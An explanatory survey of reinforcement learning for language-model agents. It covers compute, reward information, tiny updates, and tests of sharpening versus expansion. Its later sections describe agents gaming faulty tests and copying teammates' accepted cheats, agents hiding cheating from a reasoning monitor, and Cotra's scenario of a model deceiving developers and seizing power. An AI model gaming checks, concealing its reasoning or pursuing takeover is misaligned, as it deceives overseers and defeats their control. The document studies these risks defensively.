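The coding company Cursor has gone much further. Its *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports using 20 times as much reinforcement learning as for the previous version, on the same pretrained model, and more compute for post-training than for pretraining. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* describes a company chart for Composer 2.5, from May 2026, that attributes about 85% of total compute to Cursor's own further training and reinforcement learning. That would be almost six times the compute of the original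 pretraining, but the figure is second-hand and covers more than reinforcement learning. Cursor also specialises in coding and built Composer 2.5 on another company's base model, so its ratio doesn't show how OpenAI or Anthropic divide their compute.

It is also unclear what share of compute should go to reinforcement learning. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, the best share for a model with 20 million parameters rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds in a theoretical model that the best share first rises with the budget and then falls, and that pretraining always gets the most compute. Neither result comes from anything like a frontier model, but both suggest that developers shouldn't continue the recent rise in this share indefinitely.

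### How much a model can learn from a reward

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, sees a basic weakness in this shift. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), he compares how much information the two kinds of training provide. Pretraining provides the correct answer at every token. Identifying one token out of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, but a well-trained model can already predict most of that information, and Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 new bits.

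A pass-or-fail reward provides far less. If the model succeeds with probability p, the result carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0.14 when p is 2%. The model may write 10,000 tokens to earn that bit on a mathematics problem, and Ord guesses a million for a task that takes a person an hour and a half. Since a token costs about 8N operations in reinforcement learning and 6N in pretraining, the comparison for equal compute works out as follows:

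| | Bits per token, at most | Pretraining's advantage per token | Advantage for equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 3 | – | – |
| Attempts of 10,000 tokens | 0.0001 | 30,000 times | 40,000 times |
| Attempts of 1,000,000 tokens | 0.000001 | 3 million times | 4 million times |

The disadvantage grows as tasks get longer. Ord argues that reasoning models have succeeded despite this because reinforcement learning can make a model excellent at the tasks developers choose, as it did for Go. But he expects it to bring fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared when pretraining grew.

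Ord also acknowledges that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, that rewards for partial success can carry more than one bit, and that some bits are more useful than others. Learning that a repair worked, for example, is much more useful than learning the exact wording of a careless comment online. Golubev and colleagues' run supports this. At a success rate of 20%, the 3,000 pass-or-fail results from one iteration contain at most about 2,200 bits, or 270 bytes, and the results from a little over a hundred such iterations would fit in a small image file. Yet the first stage raised the agent's score from 20.5% to 35.7%. A model that already knows a lot about software may need only a little information about which of its habits work.

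The evidence on how broadly trained skills transfer is mixed. Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model only on Python, but it improved by 21.8 points across all of SWE-Bench Pro V2 and by 21.5 on the Python tasks, so the gain extended to other languages. Froger and colleagues found that gains from training on office sessions carried over to programming sessions, but gains from training on separate office tasks did not. On a memory benchmark, the separate-task training lowered success at formal physics from 35% to 25%. How far a skill transfers therefore seems to depend on how developers set up the training, and these tests all measure much narrower abilities than the general ones Ord has in mind.

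Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* responds to Ord's related argument that reinforcement learning needs enormous increases in compute for modest gains. It argues that the data behind this claim are limited and that methods have probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. Greater efficiency reduces the compute each attempt needs or helps the model learn more from it, but it doesn't change how little information a single result can provide.

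## Testing what the training added to the model

If a pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, training on such results may need to change very little in the model. Researchers test this by limiting how much of the model the training can adjust and measuring how much of the improvement remains. This test does not show whether the trained agent can do anything new, because a modest change can have a large effect on a long task.

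### How small an update can be

Even at rank 1, its smallest setting, LoRA adds about 3 million trained numbers to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method called TinyLoRA. It breaks each weight matrix W into its strongest directions, written U, Σ and V, and learns only how to combine a few fixed random matrices P between them:

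W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

Training adjusts only the numbers v, which all the layers can share, so an update can consist of a single number and still change every adapted matrix.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 91% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K after reinforcement learning with GRPO trained just 13 parameters (26 bytes), and 95% with 120 parameters. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% and 84% with updates of those sizes, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

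It is harder to say how much the 13 numbers added. The paper's text gives the untrained model's score as 76%, but its main table gives 88.2%, and 76.0% in that table is the score of a smaller model. If 88.2% is right, there was little left to gain on GSM8K. The results from training on harder competition problems are more informative:

| Trained numbers | GSM8K | MATH500 | Average of six mathematics benchmarks |
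|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2% | 64.6% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 92.8% | 78.0% | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 55.2% |

On the six-benchmark average, training 13 numbers produced about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 produced 87%. The top and bottom rows come from an earlier study, so small differences in set-up may affect these shares. Larger models needed smaller updates. Training 16 numbers in the 3-billion-parameter version produced only 29% of the full gain.

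Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge to solve the problems and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. They also hypothesize that imitation needs larger updates because a demonstration doesn't show which tokens matter, so the model has to learn the wording along with the method. Rewards, in their view, single out the features that go with success. But the model had not written the demonstrations itself. Fine-tuning it on its own correct solutions would show how much of the difference comes from unfamiliar wording.

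Another possible explanation is that Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining, so a tiny update might only have to bring out remembered solutions. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters to perform as well, and barely improved with fewer than five. But they reached 85% on GSM8K with 500 parameters, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen. All the tests were in mathematics, and the models were already instruction-tuned. An agent that has to learn an unfamiliar tool may need a larger update.

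### Counting the bits

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) offers an explanation for why rank 1 is enough. A policy-gradient update multiplies the gradient of an attempt's log probability by the attempt's advantage, A. The gradient depends on the model and on what it wrote, but not on what the verifier rewards. Everything the update reveals about the reward therefore comes through A:

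information about the reward in one attempt ≤ H(A)

where H(A) is the entropy of the advantage, about one bit for a pass-or-fail reward, however large the model is. Ord's comparison for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative rests on a similar count. In one of the lab's experiments, 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems supplied at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the model had 3 million parameters, and earlier work found that networks can store about 2 bits in each. The lab used Llama-3.1-8B for this experiment because Qwen's developers had said that their pretraining data improved its mathematics.

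The count is an upper limit, and Morris and colleagues' smallest successful updates suggest that the real amount can be far lower. Those updates consisted of 13 numbers of 16 bits each, which hold 208 bits in total, while three passes over GSM8K with four attempts per problem produce about 90,000 results. The limit may also apply only to policy-gradient methods. A method that trained the agent to predict what its tools return could learn much more from each attempt.

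*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford student project by Gernitis, disputes the explanation. Gernitis reasoned that a more informative reward should need a larger adapter. He trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH with three types of reward, given for the final answer, for each reasoning step, or for each token. The per-token reward was based on a larger model's probabilities. He compared five adapter ranks with full fine-tuning, using three random seeds for each.

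| Reward given for | Rank 1 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| Each step, at its peak | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| Each token | 42.7% | 42.0% |

Rank 1 was enough in every case, and Gernitis concludes that the difficulty of optimisation, rather than the amount of information, determines how large an adapter has to be. But the runs were probably too short to test this. Each had 1,600 attempts of at most 1,536 tokens, or under 2.5 million tokens. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about a million parameters, which could store around 2 million bits. Even at one bit per token, the richest reward would have supplied little more information than the smallest adapter could store. The test set had only 100 problems, so differences of about five points could be due to chance.

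LoRA also saves less than it seems to. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the lab's results, says that LoRA needs about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning. That figure covers only the update, where LoRA skips the gradients for the frozen matrices. Including generation, the total for a model with N weights falls from about 8N operations per token to 6N, a saving of a quarter. The saving in time is even smaller when generation is the slow part.

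### Sparse updates and forgetting

These experiments show that a small update can be enough, but not how much an unrestricted run changes the model. Morris and colleagues cite several 2025 studies on this question. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning makes small updates that leave many weights unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues found that it causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, and Rajani and colleagues found that it generally amplifies abilities the model already has.

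Rounding could account for some of the sparsity. Many training programs store weights in a 16-bit format whose values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a typical update moves a weight by about 0.000001. A weight might need some sixty updates in the same direction before its stored value changed, so it could look untouched even after many updates.

Bansal and colleagues' results on unrelated benchmarks are consistent with reduced forgetting. But reduced forgetting isn't guaranteed, since Froger and colleagues' agent got worse at formal physics after training on separate office tasks.

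### Estimating what a model can solve

Researchers usually look for new abilities by giving the trained model and the model it started from many attempts at the same problems and comparing pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c of n attempts succeed, the standard estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where the fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. For example, if 2 of 8 attempts at the leap-year bug succeed, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four contain no success, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%. Treating the observed 25% as the true success rate would give 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. This shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

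When k equals n, the estimate for a single problem is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. This makes it very sensitive to luck on hard problems. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, so two identical models would get different estimates about half the time. If a test contains many such problems, the trained model will appear to have gained the ability to solve some and lost the ability to solve others, even when the training has changed nothing.

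### The case that training only sharpens

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this test to models trained on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the success rate within 256 attempts kept falling.

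With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. The curves looked much the same for programming, where guessing a program that passes all the tests is nearly impossible.

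Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but checked this on only two problems. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes its output more varied, didn't restore the lost coverage. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. They concluded that the base model limits what this kind of reinforcement learning can achieve, but suggested that longer training, better exploration or interaction with an environment might overcome the limit.

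Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern, but explanations of its cause differ. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, a 2026 paper, sorts problems by how often the starting model solves them and finds that the losses occur on those it rarely solves. Training makes the model settle on its most common approaches, and the rare successful ones disappear. The paper proposes a way to preserve these rare approaches, which would prevent losses but not create new abilities.

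*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the choice of problems limits what training adds, because in ordinary training the model learns nothing from problems it never solves. A curriculum that works up from easier problems can help the model solve some of the hard ones and learn from them. This is consistent with Zhang, Neubig and Yue, who found that training expanded what small models could do only when the problems were slightly beyond their ability.

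Some of the differences behind this debate are small. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised its success rate in one attempt by 2.1 points but lowered its success rate within 64 attempts from 0.667 to 0.633. Those last two rates match 20/30 and 19/30, so if the test had 30 problems, the loss was a single problem.

*What Outcome RL Buys* dealt with luck more carefully. It compared 20 released models with the models they were trained from, which had already learned to reason at length. It split each gain into three parts: finishing before the token limit more often, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight tries. Solving those problems never added more than 2.1 points.

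The study then checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved. For 121 of them, it drew 56 more attempts from the starting models, which solved 87 of the problems. Of the remaining 34, 22 were no longer solved only by the trained models when the answers were generated again, and 9 differed only in the form of the answer, leaving 3. Two of the other 23 problems also held up, so only 5 of the 144 apparent gains (3.5%) were real.

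### A test with search tools

A model can in principle write a whole mathematics solution without outside help, but an agent may need information that it can get only by acting. Extra attempts don't help if each one stops too early. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured PASS@(k, T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each allows at most T rounds of tool use.

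The test used 100 problems of each of three types: competition mathematics without tools, comparison questions, and bridge questions. Comparison questions ask, for example, which of two films is older, so the agent can write both searches from the question alone. Bridge questions need searches in sequence. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the agent must first find out who the director is. Each comparison or bridge question came with ten paragraphs, two of them relevant, and the search tool returned the paragraph that best matched the query.

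All the agents started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One learned by imitation from 200 demonstrations, half for comparison questions and half for bridge questions, which Zhai and colleagues built from the data set's notes on where the answers were. Another learned by GRPO on the same 200 questions, with eight attempts per question in each of ten passes and a reward for an exact match with the answer. They then gave every agent 64 attempts at each test problem for each limit on the number of rounds. With up to five rounds of search, the number of problems solved at least once was as follows:

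| Type of problem | Starting model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Gained by reinforcement learning | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On bridge questions, the gap between the model trained with reinforcement learning and the starting model grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found. The model trained by imitation solved 3 bridge questions that the starting model missed, but missed 7 that the starting model solved. The reinforcement learning model solved 9 that the imitation model missed, and missed 1 that the imitation model solved. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do when a task requires steps that build on each other.

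### How much the counts can support

A sign test measures how easily chance could produce such counts. It uses only the problems that one model solved and the other didn't. If the models were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that solved each of these problems, like a coin toss. Six tosses split at least as unevenly as 5 to 1 with probability 14/64, or 0.22. For ten tosses and a 9 to 1 split, the probability is 22/1,024, or 0.02.

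The claim that reinforcement learning expanded the starting model's abilities is therefore weakly supported. Pooling bridge and comparison questions gives 10 to 2 and a probability of 0.04, but the decision to pool them was made after seeing the results, and the paper argues that the two types differ. The evidence that reinforcement learning beat imitation is better. However, the probability of 0.02 is weaker evidence because it comes from one of several comparisons, and the test does not account for how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

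That variation could be large. Zhai and colleagues trained the main agent once. A copy saved 150 updates before the end solved 78 bridge questions, only one more than the starting model. A variant with an added reward for exploration, which stopped early, gained 4 and lost 3. However, the main agent led by 2 to 4 bridge questions at all four search limits, each with separate attempts. This makes luck in the attempts alone a less likely explanation for its lead.

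The agent's single-attempt success rate on bridge questions also fell slightly, from 36.3% to 33.5%, although training was meant to raise it. Its searches became slightly more varied, averaging 45.5 different query sequences per question, up from 40.1 before training. More varied attempts can solve more problems in 64 tries without any new skill. Sampling the starting model at a higher temperature would test this explanation, and Zhai and colleagues list a temperature test among the checks they still have to run.

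The comparison questions are a poor measure of ability when an agent has 64 attempts. With search switched off, the imitation-trained agent answered 67 of the 100 correctly at least once, probably because many of these questions have only two plausible answers. The starting model answered 84 with one round of search and 82 with five, so part of its deficit in the table may come from searching too long. The agent trained with reinforcement learning leads the starting model's best result by two questions, rather than the four in the table.

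The two kinds of training differed in their data as well as their learning signal. Imitation used 200 demonstrations that followed a fixed pattern, while reinforcement learning produced about 16,000 attempts. The imitation-trained agent produced only 14.7 different query sequences per question, perhaps because its examples were so uniform. More varied demonstrations might have avoided some of the losses.

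The paper defines expansion as solving a problem that the starting model couldn't solve in any number of attempts. Ordinary sampling gives every sequence of tokens some probability, however small, so no trained model could meet that definition. The experiment can only show expansion within 64 attempts. The paper's analysis of how the agent changed describes "reweighting" of strategies that the starting model already had. On all five gained bridge questions, the starting model had found the first piece of information but failed to use it correctly in the next search.

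### Recovering from mistakes

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar lead on a wider range of tasks, covering programming, tool use, databases and a game. The agents trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of their starting models as the number of attempts increased. But with a tight limit on turns, their lead shrank, and sometimes the starting models did better.

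One test compared a 4-billion-parameter agent with its starting model by putting both in identical situations and scoring 16 possible next actions from each. In the game Frozen Lake, the score was the exact value of each action, and in programming it was the share of tests that passed. The trained agent's actions were better in only 42.8% of situations in the game and 46.8% in programming. After a deliberately inserted mistake, the figures rose to 65.7% and 67.3%.

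| Success after an inserted mistake | Starting model | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 38.6% | 51.3% |
| Programming | 22.9% | 38.5% |

The training seems to have taught the agent to recover from mistakes, which explains why it needs enough turns to show an advantage. Recovery also helps with the compounding errors that Ross and Bagnell found in imitation learning. The quality of each step matters more when an agent can't undo its actions, such as making payments. Zhu and colleagues suggest varying the turn limit during training, which improved results across limits and reduced the decline in the quality of single actions.

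They argue that most of the trained agent's individual actions are plausible under the starting model, but that the starting model would rarely produce them in sequence. As evidence, they show that the trained agent's successful attempts, taken whole, are far more probable under the trained model than under the starting one. This is only weak evidence of expansion, because a model's own attempts are, on average, more probable under that model than under any other. A starting model that would almost never produce one particular solution may also have many other ways to succeed.

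### A protocol for telling sharpening from expansion

A developer can avoid most of these problems by planning the comparison before training.

1. **Give both models the same conditions.** Use the same scaffold, tools, token limit and turn limit, with the token limit at least as high as in training. Repeat the test at several turn limits. Include a version of the starting model that has learned only the tool and answer formats, so that better formatting doesn't count as a new ability.
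2. **Choose enough problems.** They should be newer than the pretraining data and hard to guess. With fewer than six changed problems, a two-sided sign test can't fall below 0.05, even if every change is a gain. If the 5-to-1 ratio on bridge questions held, about 200 questions instead of 100 would bring it to 0.04.
3. **Sort the problems by the starting model's success rate.** Use a first batch of perhaps 64 attempts to separate problems it usually solves, sometimes solves, rarely solves and never solved. Better results on the middle groups are sharpening, and losses among the rarely solved problems are lost coverage.
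4. **Count gains and losses.** Report both numbers with the sign test, since the net change hides how many problems moved in each direction.
5. **Draw new attempts for every problem that only one model solved.** Leave the first batch out of the new estimate, because luck in that batch helped to select these problems. If the starting model fails 1,000 new attempts, its success rate is probably below 0.3%. This is affordable because only a few problems need it.
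6. **Read the successful attempts.** Remove lucky guesses, differences in answer format and solutions that pass only because the tests are weak.
7. **Repeat the training.** Use at least three random seeds, and compare with imitation on a similar number of varied, successful attempts.

The new attempts in step 5 then suggest how to classify each problem:

| Starting model, new attempts | Trained model, new attempts | Likely explanation |
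|---|---|---|
| Some successes | Many more successes | Sharpening |
| A few successes | A similar number | Chance in the first batch |
| None in 1,000 | Regular successes with sound reasoning | Expansion within that number of attempts |
| Some successes | None in 1,000 | Lost coverage |

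## Checking for reward hacking and unintended goals

Reading the successful attempts, as that protocol recommends, sometimes shows that an agent has learned to satisfy the verifier without doing the task. A developer can often catch this by checking the work more carefully. It is harder to tell whether an agent that does the task properly in training is pursuing the task itself or another goal that happened to coincide with it.

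### How a test can reward cheating

Suppose one of the tests for the leap-year bug mistakenly requires day 60 of 1900 to be 29 February. Since 1900 was not a leap year, every correct repair fails this test. An agent can still pass it by special-casing, which here means adding a line that returns 29 February for day 60 of 1900.

If one attempt in eight passes by special-casing the test, and the other seven repair the function correctly but fail, GRPO gives the cheat an advantage of +2.65 and each correct repair −0.38. The update then makes cheating more likely and correct repairs less likely. A difficulty filter would keep this task, since one pass in eight makes it look hard but solvable.

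Cheating can earn reward even when every test is correct, if the tests check only a few dates. As with any lenient verifier, the risk is greatest on tasks that are almost too hard for the model, and developers keep adding such tasks as the model improves. A penalty for moving away from the starting model does little to prevent cheating, because honest passes and cheats earn the same reward and so stay in the same ratio as in the starting model. On the faulty 1900 test, which no honest repair passes, a starting model that cheats 2% of the time would cheat 99.8% of the time at the optimum with a penalty weight of β = 0.1.

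### Signs of hacking during a run

One sign of reward hacking is that the training reward keeps rising while success on a separate check does not. Liu and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they trained a model on lenient tests. Forgetting can produce a similar gap, so the developer still has to find the cause.

For coding tasks, hidden tests provide a more specific check for reward hacking. For example, the agent can run five tests, and the developer later runs twenty more that the agent never sees. An agent that special-cases the visible tests will usually fail the hidden ones. If, during training, a growing share of attempts pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones, reward hacking is a likely explanation.

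Comparing the repository before and after an attempt shows whether the agent changed the tests or the grading script. Some edits are legitimate, because a good fix often adds a test. The verifier should therefore restore the original test files before it scores the attempt, and log what the agent changed.

Developers can also use tests that an honest solution can't pass. In ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems, one expected value in the visible tests is wrong. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used these problems. A program flagged suspicious submissions, and language models that were not given the experimental condition then read all of the flagged submissions and a random tenth of the rest. These models classified a submission as cheating if it named specific test inputs, broke the rules by adjusting a value to satisfy a test, or changed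 the test file. They classified a general formula that happened to fit the tests as honest.

In the first experiment, 22% of the flags were false alarms. After Vaid revised the program, fewer than 1% of the flags in the next six experiments were false alarms. The random sample of unflagged attempts also matters, because a program with no false alarms may still miss most of the cheating. If a reader finds no cheating in 300 randomly chosen unflagged attempts, the rate among all unflagged attempts is probably below 1%.

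Some hacks are only noticeable when someone inspects the output, such as the drawings in OpenEnv's pelican environment that earned credit for bicycle-like shapes. The agent's written reasoning can also help reveal hacks, since it sometimes includes a plan to cheat. However, Vaid describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers added a monitor of this reasoning to the training reward. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid it. In another experiment, penalising only the final actions also led to concealment, which carried over to new tasks. Developers who want to keep using the reasoning as evidence should therefore leave the monitor out of the reward, though this may not be enough to prevent concealment.

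### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid mainly asked whether agents copy cheating from one another. The study used released models with fixed weights, so cheating could spread only through the text they read. Each agent received a problem with a faulty test and a rule against special-casing inputs or changing tests. It could write ABORT and explain why the task was impossible. In most of the team experiments, a shared file showed teammates' submitted code, labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

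These results all come from one model, gpt-5.6-luna, in several separate experiments:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| The task and a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| An empty team record, without that sentence | 6% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
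| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and almost always rejected | 34% |

In the first round of the team experiment, 33% of agents cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Vaid calls this spontaneous, but the follow-up traces it to the sentence about acceptance, so describing how the score works was enough to cause much of the cheating.

Vaid suggests that agents may copy an accepted cheat because they take it as permission, or because it gives them working code for a test that no correct program can pass. Agents copied the same cheat at different rates when only its label changed, which supports the first explanation. The second would explain why many agents also copied rejected cheats. A probe of Llama-3.1-8B's internal activations gave a higher score for permission when the cheat was labeled "accepted" than when it had no label, but the error ranges overlapped.

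Seeing one accepted cheat also made other OpenAI models cheat more often. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Another 2026 study that Vaid cites found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied hacks far more often than GPT-5.5, so which models copy more may depend on the setting.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, when honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on the second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions contained a cheat. Two problems are too few to show how often cheating would spread through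 a network in practice.

The effect also faded when the conversation ended. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent continued from written notes alone, the figures were 39% and 32%. Reinforcement learning could make such behaviour last longer, because it changes the weights, but Vaid did not test this.

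### Remedies

Warnings helped most before the record labelled the cheat as accepted. When the record contained one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. With the label, 82% still cheated after a warning. Vaid therefore recommends running hidden tests before labelling any work as accepted. It also makes sense to run them before giving rewards in training, because a reward strengthens the behaviour before anyone reads the attempt.

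An agent also needs to be rewarded for stopping and correctly reporting a faulty test. If the report earns nothing, just like a failed repair, training gives the agent no reason to write it. Suppose a report earns 0.2 and a pass earns 1. Reporting then has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of passing is below 20%. An agent that can always pass by cheating will still earn more by cheating, so the developer needs better tests as well. The developer must also check that the agent doesn't start reporting faulty tests when a task is merely difficult.

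Hacking learned on some tasks may also spread to unrelated ones. Vaid cites four studies from 2024 and 2025 as evidence, including Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) discuss a related result, emergent misalignment, in *The Persona Selection Model*. After researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests, it began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world.

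Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what kind of character would write such code. Someone who secretly inserts a security flaw is more likely to be malicious in other ways, so training on the code also strengthens other malicious traits. This suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the developer changes the training prompt to ask for the unwanted behaviour. When the prompt explicitly requested insecure code, training on the same examples no longer made the model broadly misaligned.

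For the leap-year bug, the prompt might say that the aim is to find any way past the tests, including special-casing. Cheating would then be following instructions. This addresses the spread of bad behaviour, but it doesn't fix the tests, and the model still practises cheating. Developers would have to remove the instruction afterwards and check whether the agent cheats without it.

### What the trained agent pursues

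An agent could cheat for several different reasons, so its motive can't be identified from the cheating alone. One possible motive is to get reward. An agent that understands its training could choose whatever it expects to score well, whether or not this completes the task. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that this is a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and the agent doesn't need to reason about how to reach some further end. But the same is true of related goals. For example, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, which describes its analysis as speculation, points out that an agent might seek high reinforcement for each action instead of a high reward for the whole episode.

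*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that training doesn't produce reward-seeking by default. Training strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, its computations are probably about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the robot already has them and they contribute to the action.

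The policy-gradient formula supports part of this. The reward multiplies the change in the weights but need not appear in the model's input text. Turner also rejects the argument that selecting for high reward must produce agents that seek it, since evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people care about many other things. However, Turner's argument addresses model-free methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, and Turner acknowledges not analysing what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model's training data includes text about reinforcement learning, and the agents in Vaid's experiments could read how their work would be judged.

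In the discussion of Turner's essay, Paul Christiano replied that an agent that understands the world well would tend to score better by choosing actions for their expected reward than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour reward-seeking over time. Steven Byrnes answered that the agent might come to value task completion early, while it still coincides with reward, and then avoid experiences that would change that value. Lukas Finnveden thought this less plausible if reward and task completion always differ slightly. Verifier quality therefore matters here, because faulty tests reward an agent for departing from the task.

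A third view is that the agent plays a character it learned in pretraining. Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They cite emergent misalignment as evidence, along with findings that trained models use the same internal features for the Assistant as for characters in ordinary text. In one example, they began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about a secret goal, and the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. They consider it extremely implausible that training had encouraged this goal, which is common in writing about dangerous AI. But because the opening words led the model to name a secret goal, the example is better evidence of where it found its answer than of what goals it pursues.

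Another experiment is harder to explain by character alone. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin toss that would decide between a task Claude prefers and one it avoids. Claude completed the user's message with the result that selected the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time, while its base model usually gave both results about equal probability. Preferences learned in training had therefore affected text outside the Assistant's replies. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely their character-based account explains behaviour, and expect that much more reinforcement learning could create goals that belong to no character.

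Finally, in what researchers call goal misgeneralization, an agent may learn a goal that matches the intended one only in training. In one of Turner's examples, an agent earns reward for reaching a target that happens to be the only red object. Training then selects equally for reaching the target and for reaching red objects. Similarly, if every test in training is sound and thorough, an agent that tries to make tests pass will look the same as one that tries to write correct code, and the two will differ only when they meet a bad test.

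The four accounts make different predictions about situations that separate the reward from the task:

| What training produced | A faulty test | An offer of reward for leaving the work undone | Work that nobody scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search for reward | Cheats if this will score | Accepts | Hard to predict |
| Habits that earned reward | Cheats if similar cheats paid before | Probably keeps working | Works as on similar training tasks |
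| A character | Reports the fault, if the character is honest | Refuses, if the character is conscientious | Much the same as scored work |
| A mistaken goal, such as passing tests | Cheats | Refuses | Still tries to make tests pass |

Most experiments cover only the faulty test, where three of the four accounts can predict cheating. The offer of reward is more informative and fits Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. But the agent has to believe the offer, and it might read it as a new instruction. Different accounts can also be true of different parts of one agent. For example, Anthropic researchers trained a model that pursued reward hacking in programming but behaved well in chat.

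### The argument that training leads to deception

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, argues that reward training on a wide range of tasks would by default produce an AI that deceives its developers and eventually takes power. The argument assumes that companies race to build the strongest models they can, that human feedback on diverse tasks is enough to make those models extremely capable, and that companies take only basic safety measures. Cotra makes the first and third assumptions to clarify the problem and does not claim they are true.

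In Cotra's scenario, a company trains a model called Alex until it can make creative long-term plans and understands its own training. Human judges make systematic mistakes, so in some cases misleading them earns a higher score than honest work. Alex can recognise these cases, and training reinforces its choice to exploit them. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". Alex appears safe in every test because appearing safe also earns reward.

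After deployment, many copies of Alex speed up science and technology until people can no longer follow what they do. Seizing control would then let Alex secure its own rewards. The power and freedom from interference it gained would also help with most other goals, so Alex would have reason to seize control whether it values reward or something else. If people catch an early attempt and penalise it, the penalty may mainly teach Alex to be more patient.

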